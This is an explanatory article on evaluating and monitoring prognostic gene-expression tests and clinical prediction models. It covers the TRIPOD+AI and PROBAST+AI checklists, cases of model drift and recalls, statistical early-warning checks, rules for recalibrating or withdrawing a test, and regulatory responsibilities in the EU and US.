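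In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) also weighs cost. In 2018 it recommended EndoPredict, Oncotype DX and Prosigna for some patients with early breast cancer. It rejected MammaPrint as not cost-effective. It also rejected IHC4+C, which combines four stained proteins with clinical variables, because the test's analytical validity was uncertain. NICE made its recommendations conditional on the companies sending test data to the national cancer registry, which makes later monitoring possible.

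Payers are therefore the strongest check on clinical utility, but they act late, and patients who pay out of pocket can receive a test that no payer has agreed to cover.

### Reading a TCGA paper with TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI

Regulators see a developer's full file, but doctors and other researchers usually see only a paper. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a 27-item checklist of what that paper should report. Checking an invented but typical study against it reveals gaps. In this study, a team chooses seven genes from 20,000 using data from 400 TCGA patients, 170 of whom died. They split the patients 70/30 only after choosing the genes, divide them into two groups at the median score, and test the score in 150 outside patients, 30 of whom died.

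| What TRIPOD+AI asks for | What the example paper reports | What would satisfy the item |
|---|---|---|
| Treatments that patients received | Nothing | Treatment by group, or a statement that TCGA's records are incomplete |
| How the team arrived at the sample size | "All available patients" | A calculation based on 20,000 candidate genes and 170 deaths |
| Full model, so that others can predict for a new patient | Seven coefficients | Coefficients, scaling values and baseline survival |
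| Performance with confidence intervals | Three AUCs without intervals | C-index and calibration with intervals, in both cohorts |
| How to handle poor or missing input in use | Nothing | Minimum tumour content, and a rule for failed genes |

TRIPOD+AI covers only reporting, so a paper can satisfy every item and still describe a bad model. PROBAST+AI (2025), which Jennings and colleagues used, is for judging the model. It has 34 questions, 16 on development and 18 on evaluation, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*. They cover participants, predictors, outcome and analysis.

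The example paper does well on predictors and outcome because laboratories measured the genes without knowing who would die, and a doctor would have the values in time for the decision. It does poorly on participants because TCGA took whatever suitable samples hospitals had. It fails on analysis because there are too few deaths for the number of genes, the gene selection leaked information into the test set, and nobody checked calibration.

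One domain at high risk of bias makes the overall rating high, as *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data* explains. The example would get the same rating if its only fault were the analysis, so the rating does not show how wrong a model's predictions are. Each rating covers one model and one outcome. *AI-Driven Predictive Models of Early Recurrence of HCC After Surgical Resection*, a review of liver cancer models, chose one such pair per study in advance. A paper that offers a gene score and a chart combining it with stage would need two assessments for a full appraisal.

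Poor reporting limits what PROBAST+AI can assess. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the older PROBAST because many of the studies it reviewed did not report tuning, calibration or safeguards against leakage, and a full PROBAST+AI assessment would mostly have measured those omissions.

### What can change once a test is in use

A test that passed every review can later become inaccurate if the assay, the patients or their treatment change. Published accounts of monitoring gene expression scores in routine care are scarce, so the clearest cases come from other clinical models.

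The logistic EuroSCORE used data from patients treated in the 1990s to predict death after heart surgery. As surgery improved, its predictions became too high, and by 2011 they were more than twice the observed death rate in the UK. Its developers replaced it with a new version.

The University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alert from the software company Epic in April 2020 because covid-19 had changed the hospital's patients and the model was raising false alarms (*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Wong, Otles and colleagues later tested the model on earlier patients at the same hospital (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). Its AUC was 0.63 and it missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, so it had performed poorly even before the pandemic.

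New models can also be withdrawn. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that 60 of 950 FDA-authorised AI devices had been recalled, and that 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Most AI devices analyse medical images and many recalls concern software faults, so these figures are weak evidence of how often predictions drift.

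### Early warnings

Hospitals discover a faulty sepsis alert within days, but five-year survival takes years to observe. A laboratory that predicts it therefore has to rely at first on other measurements, such as scores, failure rates and results from reference samples.

Suppose a laboratory tests 100 patients a month, their scores have a standard deviation of 1, and a new reagent raises every score by 0.2, which multiplies every predicted hazard by 1.22. The monthly average score has a standard error of 0.1, so the shift is only two standard errors. If an alarm is set at three standard errors, the laboratory has a 16% chance of detecting the shift in any given month and would take about six months on average.

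Suppose the laboratory also runs a reference sample 20 times a month, and repeated tests of it have a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error of its monthly average is 0.045, so the same shift is 4.5 standard errors, and the chance of an alarm in the first month is 93%. Reference samples are more sensitive because they exclude the differences between patients. They also help identify the cause of a shift.

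| Reference samples | Patients' scores | Early deaths or relapses | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | Shifted by a similar amount | Not yet informative | Assay |
| Steady | Shifted overall, steady within each stage | As predicted | Case mix |
| Steady | Shifted within each stage | Not yet informative | Tissue handling, or a new kind of patient |
| Steady | Steady | Fewer or more than predicted | Treatment, or the way hospitals record outcomes |

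The alarm threshold matters because laboratories track many signals. Ten signals checked monthly at the usual 5% level would produce about six false alarms a year. Limits at three standard errors would produce about one every three years.

### Checking a five-year prediction sooner

Developers can use outcomes before five years have passed. A model with a baseline survival curve predicts risk at every time point, so they can compare the deaths so far with the number the model predicts for the time each patient has been under observation.

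If a test's patients have an average five-year risk of death of 20%, or about 4.5% a year at a constant rate, a new drug that cuts every patient's hazard by 30% lowers the true five-year risk to 14.5%. Detecting the change with 80% power takes about 62 observed deaths, compared with the 88 the model would have predicted by then. If laboratories test 500 patients a year, it takes just under three years after the drug arrives to observe that many deaths. As with local validation, a single hospital would see too few deaths, so hospitals have to pool their data.

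Early outcomes can give a misleading picture of a model's accuracy. In cancers that often return late, such as hormone-receptor-positive breast cancer, a model can predict accurately at two years but poorly at ten. Delays in recording deaths also make a model seem to overestimate risk. If 15% of deaths have not yet reached the database, the ratio of observed to expected deaths for a well-calibrated model falls from 1 to 0.85.

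Using a prognostic test changes outcomes, as van Amsterdam and colleagues showed, so each patient's record should include the treatment given. For a test that spares low-risk patients chemotherapy, the most useful single check is the relapse rate among patients who skipped it.

### Recalibrating, updating or withdrawing

Before launch, developers should write down which findings will trigger which actions. Otherwise they may be tempted to explain away each bad result. The table gives one possible set of rules.

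| Finding | Action | Who must approve or know |
|---|---|---|
| Reference samples outside their limits | Stop reporting, fix the assay, retest affected patients | Laboratory director, and the doctors who received the results |
| Average risk wrong, ranking intact, treatment change understood | Re-estimate the baseline survival | FDA plan if there is one; notified body if the change is significant |
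| A new treatment helps some patients much more than others | Refit the coefficients and validate again | Probably a new FDA submission, and a new review in the EU |
| Poor results in one group of patients | Stop using the test in that group | Doctors, regulators and payers |
| No useful gain over stage and grade, with a narrow confidence interval | Withdraw the test | Everyone who uses it |

Laboratories should find the cause of miscalibration before recalibrating a model, because recalibration can hide harm that the test itself has caused. In the United States, a laboratory offering its own test must validate changes under CLIA, but outside New York it generally does not need permission to make them.

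### Who is responsible

In the EU, the manufacturer must run a post-market surveillance system. For class C tests, this includes a safety report updated at least once a year, where the checks above would fit well. From August 2028, hospitals that use high-risk AI must monitor it, tell the manufacturer about problems and keep its logs for at least six months. Six months is too short to check a five-year prediction, so hospitals need to keep the score, the assay version and the treatment until the outcome is known.

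In the United States, manufacturers must report to the FDA when a device may have caused a death or serious injury. For a laboratory-developed test, the laboratory's director has the main responsibility.

Incident reports are a poor way to find a miscalibrated model. Suppose a test gives 1,000 patients a 5% risk of relapse when the true risk is 10%. About 100 will relapse instead of the predicted 50, but each relapse on its own looks like one of the 50. Finding the error requires counting relapses across the whole group.

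Most TCGA scores are formulas published in journals. They have no manufacturer, and their developers have no duty to correct them when treatment changes. A hospital that programs one into its own system takes on the work of validating and monitoring it, usually without the data used to build it.
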